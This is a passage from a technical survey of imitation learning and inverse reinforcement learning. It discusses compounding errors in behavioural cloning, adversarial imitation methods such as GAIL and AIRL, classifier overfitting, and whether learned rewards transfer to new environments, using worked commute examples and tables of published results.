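Much of the disagreement about sensitivity comes from differences in how much of the reward is unknown. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner had to infer a single number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate had noted earlier that their negative results may not hold under such tight restrictions. For instance, if only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor does not change which policies are optimal. A learner that has to infer the reward for every road can still be misled, because it can always explain an expert's false belief or impatience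 as a dislike of particular roads.

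## How do behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation overfit?

Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions without assuming anything about the reasons for them, so it can't wrongly model an impatient expert as one who dislikes particular roads. Adversarial imitation grew out of maximum-entropy IRL and trains a policy against a classifier. Comparing both methods with maximum-entropy IRL helps show how much the entropy term contributes to overfitting or protects against it.

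### Cloning away from the recorded states

A cloned policy can overfit by memorising the expert's accidental choices, and a test on held-out demonstrations will reveal this. The test can miss a second problem, because held-out demonstrations contain only states that the expert reached. A policy that makes one mistake may land in a state that the expert never reached, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to make another mistake.

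Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, the task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

The policy follows the expert until its first mistake. The probability that this mistake occurs within T steps is at most Tε, and it can spoil up to T steps.

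The quadratic growth can happen. Suppose a road has a ditch on each side, and at every step the policy steers into a ditch with probability 0.001 and can't get out again. If each step in the ditch adds 1 to the cost, the expected cost is 4.9 over 100 steps and 368 over 1,000 steps, which is 75 times as high for a drive ten times as long. In both cases, the policy would be 99.9% accurate when tested on the expert's own states.

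Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It runs the learned policy, asks the expert what to do in the states the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data, and trains again. If the policy's error is ε in the states it visits, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. On the road with ditches, u is close to T and the new bound is no better than the old one. On a road where the expert could steer back within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions during training, so it can't be used with only a file of old taxi trips.

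### When longer tasks do no extra harm

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra showed that quadratic growth is not inherent to behavioural cloning. The classical bound takes the error per step as given, whereas they analysed how well a policy performs after training on n complete trajectories with log loss. The policy doesn't affect the transition probabilities, so minimising the log loss at every step also maximises the likelihood of whole trajectories, and the resulting guarantee covers whole trajectories.

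The simplest case has a deterministic expert whose policy is one of N candidates. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere along a fraction q of trajectories has only a (1 − q)ⁿ chance of agreeing with all n demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that does agree with them therefore departs from the expert on at most

log(N/δ) / n

of trajectories. The length of the trajectories does not appear in this formula. A departure costs at most T, so the extra cost is at most T log(N/δ)/n, which grows linearly. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the policy departs from the expert on at most 1.7% of trajectories, and over 100 steps the extra cost is at most 1.7. An analyst who knew only that the error per step was at most 1.7% would get a classical bound of 168, more than the largest possible cost of 100.

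With log loss, the argument also covers experts who choose at random, although the error then generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The argument still requires that the number of candidate policies not grow too quickly with the length of the task. If a learner fits a separate policy for every step, log N is proportional to T and the quadratic growth returns. The argument also requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates, or close to one of them.

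*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested cloning when the second condition fails. The learner saw only part of the simulated state and copied an expert that saw all of it, so no available policy could match the expert. Cloning's shortfall grew strongly with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues had found little growth on similar tasks when the learner could represent the expert's policy, so misspecification may be a more basic cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data. More demonstrations of the same kind would not fix misspecification. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that, in the worst case, a misspecified learner's error relative to the best available policy grows in proportion to the horizon, and that an efficient algorithm probably could not do much better.

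### Small errors in continuous actions

The counting argument fails when actions are continuous, as in moving a robot arm or steering a car. A cloned steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly, so every trajectory deviates a little, and the result depends on whether the environment magnifies the difference. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of simple policies can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the expert and the environment are smooth, deterministic and stable. For discrete actions, such as choosing tokens in a language model's supervised fine-tuning, the error grows at most polynomially.

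*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst-case growth factor of 2ᴴ for errors over H steps. At that rate, a one-millimetre error exceeds a metre after ten steps. Robot policies often use action chunking, in which the policy predicts the next k actions together and carries them out before observing the state again. This lowers the growth factor to about (k + 1)^(H/k). For 20 steps and chunks of four, the factor falls from about a million to about 3,000, ignoring constants. A policy that chooses each action separately, but from an earlier state, gets the same reduction, so the benefit comes from predicting actions from past states rather than from committing to a plan.

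Another remedy is to add noise while the expert demonstrates, so that the recordings cover more of the surrounding states, including recoveries from small errors. This helps because, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out, supervised learning on an expert's trajectories can only guarantee that the policy matches the expert near those trajectories.

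These are worst-case theorems, and recent tests suggest that compounding errors are often a secondary problem in practice. In the robot-control experiments of *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors played a significant part only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations. It mattered more whether the expert's actions depended only on the present state. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on the table-top ball game Klask, found that 60 times as many demonstrations did not close cloning's performance gap, so overfitting to a small sample can't be the main explanation for that gap.

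### Where cloning and maximum-entropy IRL agree

With a finite number of states and actions, the simplest cloned policy is a table of probabilities. If the demonstrations contain n(s) visits to state s, and the expert took action a on n(s,a) of them, log loss is lowest at

π(a|s) = n(s,a) / n(s)

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved an equivalence which implies that maximum-entropy IRL with an unrestricted cost produces the same table of action frequencies as behavioural cloning. The frequencies can differ slightly, though, if a state recurs at different times, because matching discounted occupancy gives earlier visits more weight.

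Neither method learns anything about a state that no trajectory reached. The cloning table has no row for such a state, and an unrestricted IRL learner can assign it any cost, because it can adjust the costs of the recorded actions to compensate.

Restricting the cost lets the learner use information about the environment. Suppose the only cost is 1.54 per mile, as in the earlier fit to the commuter's ten trips. In a village that the commuter never visited, one lane reaches work in two miles and another in three. The learner has a map showing where both lanes lead, so it predicts that the commuter would take the shorter one 82% of the time. A neural network trained by cloning would also make a prediction for the village, but it would extrapolate from how similar the village looks to recorded places, not from where the lanes go. IRL's prediction is better only if the commuter really does choose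 routes by mileage.

### Training against a classifier

Most environments have too many states for a table, and few analysts can name the right features in advance. Ho and Ermon designed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) for this situation. Starting from their theorem, which turns a regulariser on costs into a penalty on mismatched behaviour, they chose a regulariser that allows any cost function whose values are all negative. It penalises costs close to zero on the recorded state-action pairs. The resulting mismatch penalty is the best score that a classifier can get when it tries to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's:

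max over D: E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s,a))]

Here D(s,a) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the policy. If D can be any function, the best score equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. This divergence adds up how far each distribution is from the average of the two. It is symmetric and always finite. The full objective is this divergence minus λ times causal entropy, and the algorithm pursues it in a loop:

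1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the classifier to raise D on those pairs and lower it on the demonstrations.
3. Use log D(s,a) as a cost, and take a reinforcement learning step that reduces expected cost minus λ times causal entropy. A limit on how far the policy can move keeps noise from derailing it.
4. Repeat.

Suppose a commuting policy starts by taking the highway, bridge and tunnel equally often, while the recorded trips split 70/30/0. For each route, the best classifier outputs the policy's share divided by the sum of the policy's and the recorded shares, which is 0.32 for the highway, 0.53 for the bridge and 1 for the tunnel. The costs are the logarithms of these numbers, −1.13, −0.64 and 0, so the policy moves toward the highway and away from the tunnel. Once the policy also splits 70/30/0, the classifier outputs 0.5 for both recorded routes,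 and their costs are equal.

An ideal classifier therefore makes the policy reproduce the sample, just as an unrestricted cost does. In continuous environments the policy can't generally do even this, because it almost never returns to exactly a recorded state. A sufficiently powerful classifier could memorise every recorded pair and recognise it whatever the policy did, so the policy would get no signal for how to improve. GAIL depends on a classifier that is too limited, or too briefly trained, to memorise the pairs.

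### The 2016 tests

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. They trained an expert on each task's true cost and recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with two methods whose costs were weighted sums of features. One limited the weights as in Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, and the other as in Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method. All the methods trained policy networks of the same size.

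The scores below come from rescaling their results so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Task | Trajectories | Cloning | Feature matching | Game-theoretic | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −0.04 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1.01 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.08 |
| Hopper | 4 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Hopper | 25 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Ant | 4 | 0.39 | −0.46 | −1.32 | 0.76 |
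| Ant | 25 | 0.77 | −1.18 | −0.74 | 0.98 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 1.08 |

Cloning generally improved with more data, which is consistent with overfitting on the smaller datasets. The linear-cost methods improved little or not at all on most of these tasks, which suggests a systematic error from features that could not describe the expert's behaviour. GAIL performed close to the expert's level in almost every test, but it needed a lot of practice in the simulator, whereas cloning needs none.

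Some of the numbers are erratic. On a fifth robot, Walker, cloning scored 0.89 with 11 trajectories but only 0.24 with 25. For the larger tasks, the averages appear to come from running a single trained policy several times, so they leave out the variation between training runs.

GAIL's costs may also have helped it by rewarding the policy for staying upright, whether or not it imitated the expert. Every cost is negative, so each extra step earns a bonus, and on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid an episode ends early if the robot falls. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) found that the same cost did much better than alternatives on such tasks, but that the advantage disappeared after correcting for differences in episode length. The paper concluded that the bonus for staying upright had driven much of the learning. The bonus can't explain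 the HalfCheetah result, because those episodes all have the same length.

### The single test of the entropy weight

On eight of the nine tasks, Ho and Ermon set λ to zero. They used the entropy term only on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target and on which cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. The scores are on the same scale as before:

| Trajectories | Cloning | GAIL, λ = 0 | GAIL, λ = 0.001 | GAIL, λ = 0.01 |
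|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | −0.61 | 0.28 | −0.09 |
| 11 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 18 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

With four trajectories, raising λ from 0 to 0.001 improved GAIL significantly (one-sided test at the 5% level, across repeated training runs), but GAIL still did much worse than cloning. The table contains five other comparisons with λ = 0. In the two with 11 trajectories, GAIL scored slightly lower with positive λ.

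The small entropy weight probably helped by keeping the policy exploring during training, rather than by changing GAIL's target policy. In the earlier example of three car parks with recorded frequencies of 80%, 20% and 0%, an ideal classifier and λ = 0.001 would lower the 80% only to 79.96% and leave the 0% practically unchanged. A λ of 1 would give 50%, 31% and 19%. The comparison is rough because Reacher's actions are continuous.

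GAIL's success in 2016 is therefore not evidence that entropy prevents overfitting. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) correctly lists maximising entropy as one of three parts of GAIL's objective, but a reader could easily credit the entropy term with results that Ho and Ermon got without it.

### Why adversarial methods beat cloning

If entropy doesn't explain the gap between GAIL and cloning, the divergence that each method minimises might. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) compares the methods on this basis. It also covers adversarial IRL (AIRL) and FAIRL, a variant that the paper introduces. AIRL is a relative of GAIL that gives the policy the reward log(1 − D) − log D and can also recover a reward function.

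The last column of the table applies each measure to the commute, counting each route as one outcome. It shows the penalty on the commuter's true policy of 60/20/20 when the demonstrations split 70/30/0.

| Method | What it minimises | Penalty on the true policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Divergence of the expert's action choices from the policy's, in the expert's states | 0.23 |
| FAIRL | Divergence of the expert's occupancy from the policy's | 0.23 |
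| AIRL | Divergence of the policy's occupancy from the expert's | Infinite |
| GAIL, λ = 0 | Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.15 |

A policy that copied the 70/30/0 split would have a penalty of zero under every measure, so all four methods favour the sample's chance variation over the true policy, though to different degrees. AIRL's divergence completely rules out any use of the tunnel, including the true policy's, because no recorded trip takes it.

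AIRL's objective also contains an entropy term of its own:

D(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = −Σ ρ_π log ρ_E − H(ρ_π)

Here H(ρ_π) is the entropy of the whole occupancy measure, including states, and its weight is always 1. The two terms together are smallest when the policy's occupancy measure equals the recorded one, so an objective that rewards randomness can still lead the policy to match the demonstrations exactly.

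Unlike GAIL and AIRL, cloning matches the expert's actions only in the expert's states, without trying to visit those states as often as the expert does. It also measures the divergence in the opposite direction from AIRL. To separate the effects of these two differences, Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL, which uses cloning's direction but also matches how often the expert visits each state. They trained each method on 4, 16 or 32 trajectories from four simulated robots, keeping every twentieth step. AIRL and FAIRL both beat cloning by a wide margin on all four robots. On HalfCheetah with four trajectories, cloning earned a total reward of −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924. With 32 trajectories, cloning earned 872, AIRL 8,347 and FAIRL 8,302.

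Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that matching the expert's states explains most of the advantage over behavioural cloning. The experiment supports this explanation over the direction of the divergence, but it can't separate the effect of matching states from that of training in the simulator. FAIRL, unlike cloning, also trains there, and a policy can hardly learn which states it visits without such training. DAgger, which also corrects the policy in states the policy itself visits, got results similar to those of the adversarial methods with 32 trajectories.

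The direction of the divergence matters more when experts do the same thing in different ways. Suppose half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and the policy can represent only a single bell curve of steering angles. Cloning with log loss centres the curve between the two groups, so the car steers into the obstacle. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) argues that both cloning and GAIL often interpolate like this, and recommends AIRL's direction, which favours choosing one side. On small samples, however, that direction also carries the infinite penalty on anything the demonstrations happen to omit.

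### When the classifier overfits

In adversarial imitation, both the classifier and the policy can overfit. The classifier may recognise the demonstrations by details irrelevant to the task, and the policy is then rewarded for reproducing those details or gets no useful reward. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that classifiers working from camera images tend to learn such accidental associations. For example, if the lighting differed between the human demonstrations and the robot's practice, a classifier could tell them apart by brightness alone. Constraining the classifier during training let their robot policies learn manipulation tasks on which ordinary GAIL did clearly worse.

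In the largest comparison of remedies, Orsini and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks and varied over 50 design choices. They used 11 demonstrations per task and kept every twentieth step. They tested seven ways of restraining the classifier. Some came from adversarial learning, such as a gradient penalty, which discourages the output from changing quickly as the input changes, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can magnify differences between inputs. Others are standard in supervised learning, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and weight decay, which shrinks its parameters.

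Spectral normalisation performed best overall, slightly ahead of the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay. The standard methods needed unusually strong settings, such as dropout that switched off half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units. Regularisation made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks. A classifier without explicit regularisation performed best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, which suggests that slow training is itself a form of regularisation.

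One of the seven was an entropy bonus, but it applied to the classifier's output to discourage overconfident labels, not to the policy's causal entropy. The study does offer indirect evidence on policy entropy. One of its reinforcement learning algorithms, soft actor-critic, rewards random action choices, while two others, TD3 and D4PG, don't. All three performed about equally well overall, which gives no sign that policy entropy was decisive. This is weaker evidence than a direct test of λ because the algorithms also differ in other ways.

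On two tasks performed with a simulated hand, opening a door and hammering a nail, regularising the classifier helped more when the demonstrations came from people than when they came from a trained agent. Smaller classifiers and lower learning rates also worked better with the human data. Orsini and colleagues infer that the idiosyncrasies of human behaviour are easier to overfit. GAIL's cost did better than AIRL's on the human data, perhaps because the divergence it minimises stays finite when the agent cannot match the demonstrations exactly. An exact match may well have been impossible here, since people could stop when they had finished but the agent had to continue for 200 steps. Two tasks are too few to be conclusive, but they are a reason to be cautious about the many older results that used only artificial experts, including those of Ho and Ermon and of Ghasemipour and colleagues.

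Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that adversarial training is still hard to get right. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) examined a classifier that rewards simulated characters for moving like recorded ones. When the policy was paused and the classifier kept training, the rewards varied widely even though the behaviour hadn't changed, so the policy would have been learning from a shifting reward. The paper also reports that learning suffers when the classifier can perfectly distinguish simulated motion from recorded motion.

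A classifier can also fail without any sign of overfitting. In *KlaskTron-IL*, GAIL's policy played badly even though its classifier was right only 55% to 60% of the time. Accuracy near 50% normally means that the policy is hard to distinguish from the expert. The classifier's scores fell steadily as the player's peg moved away from the ball, so it had learned that experts stay close to the ball, and apparently little else of use. It scored single moments and could not identify a good sequence of moves. This is closer to underfitting, so restraining the classifier further would be the wrong remedy.

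*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) recommended non-adversarial methods after tuning a range of algorithms in the same way. Other researchers are still trying to stabilise adversarial methods. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for better formulas for turning the classifier's output into a reward, though better formulas can't supply missing demonstrations. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) notes that adversarial losses depend heavily on the coverage and quality of the demonstrations, and that efforts to use fewer demonstrations make this problem worse.

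### Margins and priors

Two older families of IRL respond differently to small samples. Maximum-margin methods look for a cost under which the expert beats every alternative by as much as possible. The commuter's mixture of routes can't beat its own best route, so the best achievable result is a tie, in which the highway and the bridge cost the same and the tunnel costs at least as much. The result is the same whether the commuter took the highway on six trips out of ten or on nine. The method is therefore insensitive to chance variation in the frequencies, but it also can't use them to infer how strongly the commuter prefers a route. A single tunnel trip, perhaps taken by mistake, would force the tunnel to cost the same as the other routes. Practical versions reduce this effect by penalising constraint violations instead of forbidding them, which acts as another regulariser.

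Bayesian IRL starts with a prior distribution over costs and updates it with the demonstrations, so it keeps many plausible costs instead of choosing one. All three recorded trips through the junction used the bridge, so a maximum-likelihood fit with a separate tunnel cost gives the tunnel a probability of zero. With a Bayesian prior that treats every probability of taking the bridge as equally likely, the average prediction after these three trips is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80% for the bridge and 20% for the tunnel. After 30 bridge trips and no tunnel trips, the tunnel's probability falls to 3%.

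The prior thus acts as a cost regulariser that weakens as demonstrations accumulate. It protects against overfitting only as well as it describes the expert, and most Bayesian methods keep the softmax rule and its systematic errors. They must also re-solve the decision problem for each cost function they consider, which takes a lot of computation in large environments.

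## Does a maximum-entropy cost work in new situations?

The main reason for learning a cost is to train a new policy on it when something changes, such as a robot's starting position or a city's roads. Whether that works depends on the cost assigned to states and routes that the demonstrations never showed. Most researchers who study this question use rewards instead of costs.

### High reward only near the demonstrations

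Suppose the reward depends only on the state and can take any value there. The likelihood gradient for one state's reward is then

(expert's visits to the state) − (policy's visits to the state)

Early in training, the policy visits many states outside the demonstrations, so those states lose reward and the demonstrated states gain it. Once the policy follows the demonstrated paths, the increases and decreases cancel and the reward stops changing.

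The learned reward can be high only along the demonstrated paths. A policy trained together with this reward already follows those paths, so it imitates the expert well, but a new policy that starts elsewhere has to find them by chance.

Szot and colleagues designed their method, BC-IRL, to avoid this. It has two levels. The first takes a reinforcement learning step that changes the policy's parameters θ under the current reward R_ψ:

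θ′ = θ + α × (policy gradient under R_ψ)

The second changes the reward's parameters ψ to reduce the gap between the updated policy's actions and the expert's in the demonstrated states:

Σ (π_θ′(s) − a)²

The learner differentiates through the first step to find how each change in the reward would have changed the policy. Suppose the policy drifts to the left of a demonstrated path and then turns back toward the goal. The likelihood gradient lowers the reward on the left because the expert never went there, whereas BC-IRL raises it if doing so would bring the policy's actions in the demonstrated states closer to the expert's. BC-IRL therefore trains the reward in all the states the policy explores.

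The second level uses the behavioural cloning loss only to adjust the reward, while the policy learns by trial and error. The method can't use reinforcement learning algorithms such as soft actor-critic, whose policy updates use only estimated values, because the learner can't trace the reward's effect through those updates.

### New starting points

In the simplest test, an agent had five steps to reach the centre of a plane, with one demonstration from each of four corners. After learning a reward, Szot and colleagues trained a new policy on it for 5 million steps, either from the original starting area or from one that did not overlap with it. The table gives the final squared distance from the goal, averaged over three runs. The exact maximum-entropy method computes the normalising sum Z by dividing the plane into cells. The f-IRL method adjusts the reward to reduce a divergence between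 the states that the expert and the policy visit.

| Method | Original starts | New starts |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| Exact maximum entropy | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| f-IRL | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Guided cost learning | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

BC-IRL has the best averages, but some methods' results varied widely between runs. Szot and colleagues label the spreads standard errors, but at least one is larger than its mean, which is impossible for the standard error of three non-negative results. They are more likely standard deviations across runs. If so, adversarial IRL's average of 0.53 comes from one run that ended about 1.4 from the goal and two that ended within 0.2, and exact maximum entropy's 0.36 comes from one bad run and two nearly perfect ones. Exact maximum entropy also did almost as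 badly from the original starts, so new starts were not its main problem. Only f-IRL clearly did worse from the new starts.

More training also helped. After 15 million steps, the new policy trained on adversarial IRL's reward ended 0.08 from the goal when it began at the new starts, as close as when it began at the original ones. The reward still peaked within 0.04 of the goal because all four demonstrations end at the centre, but it gave the policy little guidance on how to get there.

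A reward can fail this kind of test without overfitting. Szot and colleagues also tried a handwritten reward, given only at the goal, in a second version of the task with an obstacle in the way. This reward described the task correctly, but the policy trained on it got no closer to the goal. The test therefore measures both how well a reward captures what the expert wanted and how easy it is to learn from.

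The results on the obstacle version also weaken the case against maximum entropy. With 100 demonstrations, BC-IRL ended at 0.79 ± 0.65 from new starts and exact maximum entropy at 0.83 ± 0.01, which is no real difference. Adversarial IRL and f-IRL ended at 1.42 and 1.53.

### Reaching farther with a robot arm

Fetch Reach was a harder simulated task in which a seven-jointed arm had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a target. The targets in the 100 demonstrations were inside a cube with 20 cm sides, and the tests used larger cubes. The table shows success rates for new policies trained on the learned rewards and for policies transferred without further training.

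| Side of test cube | BC-IRL reward | Adversarial IRL reward | Adversarial IRL policy | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 89% | 86% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 38% | 35% |

The cube in the middle row has eight times the volume of the original. There, retraining on adversarial IRL's reward worked 94% of the time, while reusing its policy worked only 57% of the time. So a maximum-entropy reward generalised well beyond the demonstrations, up to a point. In the largest cube, fewer than 5% of the targets lay in the original region, and retraining on the reward was no better than reusing the policy.

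In a separate set of runs on the largest cube, adversarial IRL succeeded 42% of the time with five demonstrations and 38% with 100. A likely explanation is that all the demonstrations came from the same small region, so even 100 of them contained little information about targets far outside it. Overfitting to accidents of the sample is a less likely explanation, because more demonstrations should have reduced it.

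BC-IRL's advantage in transfer was also less clear on a third task, in which a three-fingered robot learned from one demonstration. Moving to new starts raised BC-IRL's error from 0.002 to about 0.006 and adversarial IRL's from 0.007 to 0.012. BC-IRL was more accurate throughout, but both methods' errors rose by about the same amount.

### Is the entropy objective to blame?

Szot and colleagues attribute the poor rewards to the maximum-entropy objective. In the point-mass task, though, every method fitted 20 demonstrated states using a neural network with 128 hidden units and about 500 parameters. If the reward had been a single weight times the squared distance from the centre, maximum-entropy training would have fitted only that weight, and any positive penalty on distance would have guided the agent toward the centre from every direction.

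The randomness of the new policies can't explain the gap either. All the methods trained them with the same entropy bonus, 0.0001 in the point-mass task and zero in Fetch Reach, so the gap came from the rewards. To tell whether the entropy objective or the flexible reward caused it, an experiment would have to keep the objective and change only what the reward can depend on. An earlier paper on adversarial IRL includes such a comparison.

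### Separating the goal from the map

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) considered changes to the environment itself. To see why these are difficult, suppose the driver in the commute example has a true cost of 1.54 per mile, and so takes the highway on 70% of trips and the bridge and tunnel on 15% each. A learner with an unrestricted cost can reproduce this split exactly by using −log π(a|s) as the cost, which is 0.36 for the highway, 1.20 for the side road, and 0.69 each for the bridge and the tunnel.

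Now the city extends the side road straight to work, making the trip two miles. The driver takes it 99% of the time under the true cost, but still only 30% of the time under the learned cost, because the 1.20 includes the cost of a junction that is no longer on the route. This error comes from potential shaping, which does no harm on the map where the learner fitted the cost but can mislead on a different map. It isn't overfitting, because a million trips on the old map would allow the same mistake.

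Adversarial IRL builds a reward f into its classifier. If D is again the probability that a state-action pair came from the policy, then

D(s,a) = π(a|s) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

The policy's training reward, log(1 − D) − log D, simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises f plus its own entropy, with a weight of 1 on the entropy. When the policy matches the expert, D is one half everywhere and f equals log π(a|s), which is the misleading cost from the commute with its sign reversed. GAIL's classifier also ends at one half, but it contains no separate f, so training leaves no usable reward.

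Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h can account for the value of the state an action leads to, while g, the part reused in new situations, depends only on the current state. If the true reward also depends only on the state and transitions are deterministic, a perfectly trained g equals the true reward plus a constant.

The proof also requires every state to be linked to every other, either directly or through a chain of linked states. Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The commute fails this condition because no road leads back to home. Letting the driver wait at home for a step would fix this, since home, the junction and work would then all be reachable from home in one step.

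A state-only reward suits a map whose states are road segments, because each segment has its own length. It can't describe the commute as set up here, where the highway and the side road are two actions in the same state.

Fu and colleagues tested transfer on a maze whose wall moved after training and on a four-legged robot (the "ant") that lost the use of two legs. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better.

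| What the test used | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, state-only reward | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied from GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

Both versions of adversarial IRL used the same entropy weight on each task, 1 in the maze and 0.1 for the ant. With the reward restricted to depend only on the state, transfer went from failing to near-perfect in the maze and partly successful with the ant, which is strong evidence that the entropy objective alone doesn't prevent transfer. But the restriction lowered the score on HalfCheetah, where nothing changed between training and testing, from 1,840 with the state-action reward to 892 with the state-only reward, as one would expect if the true reward depends partly on the robot's actions.

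The adversarial IRL that Szot and colleagues tested also had a state-only reward and a separate shaping term, so this restriction doesn't by itself prevent ridges. However, Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g in their continuous control tests, and a linear function can't form a ridge along a path. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks also differed, but it makes the neural reward's flexibility the likelier cause of the ridges.

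Fu and colleagues also noticed that late in training, the classifier receives samples only from a nearly finished policy, so the reward can lose the signals that guided earlier, less skilled versions of the policy. They partly corrected this by mixing in samples from the previous 20 rounds. The same problem may explain guided cost learning's result in the point-mass task. Its policy reached the goal exactly while the reward was still changing, but a new policy trained on the final reward ended far from the goal, even when it started from the original positions.

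### Watching the expert on two maps

Observing the expert in a second environment can also remove the ambiguity, without restricting the reward to states. On the new map, the commuter's 99% preference for the side road implies that the side road costs 4.62 less than the highway. On the old map, the side road and everything after it cost 0.85 more than the highway, so the junction's soft value must be 4.62 + 0.85 = 5.47. The commuter chooses evenly between the bridge and the tunnel at the junction, so adding back log 2 gives the correct cost of 6.16 for each.

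Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is possible in general. One expert's policy leaves a free number for every state, namely the potential that shaping adds there. Two experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant exactly when no other shaping is invisible in both environments. For |S| states, this means that the matrix with rows

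[ I − γ₁T₁(a) , I − γ₂T₂(a) ] for each action a

has rank 2|S| − 1, where T₁ and T₂ hold the two environments' transition probabilities. On a grid of 100 cells, it was enough that random moves replaced the chosen ones 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other. Two experts with different discount factors on the same grid also sufficed.

If part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state, the reward stays ambiguous however many experts the learner observes. But the learner may not need the full reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that rewards learned in two environments work in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would reveal nothing new. On a grid with random wind, observing four experts who faced different wind patterns was enough to plan optimally for any other pattern, although the reward remained unknown.

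Expert data from a single environment can't determine an unrestricted reward up to a constant if there is more than one state. Restricting the reward to a suitable list of features can make this possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that exact transfer to every small change in the transition probabilities, and to any safety limits, requires knowing the reward up to a constant.

These theorems assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. With ten trips on the new map, there is a 90% chance that all ten use the side road, in which case the learner could not estimate the 4.62. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of how badly a learner can do without exact policies. An agent moves between two states and earns a reward of 1 in the second. In both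 training environments, its actions have almost no effect on where it goes next, so the expert chooses nearly at random. The rank condition holds, but a reward with the sign reversed explains the behaviour almost equally well. If actions fully determined the next state, with λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the expert would choose the second state 71% of the time, while a policy trained on the reversed reward would choose it 29% of the time.

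"Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning" replaces the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how much two experts' environments differ. For each environment, it takes the set of shaping changes to the reward that don't affect the expert's behavior, then measures the angles between these sets. When the angles are small, small errors in what is learned from either expert can cause a large error in the recovered reward. The paper's guarantees cover any new environment if the two experts' environments are different enough. With only one expert, they cover only small changes to that expert's environment.

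### Learning for a particular destination

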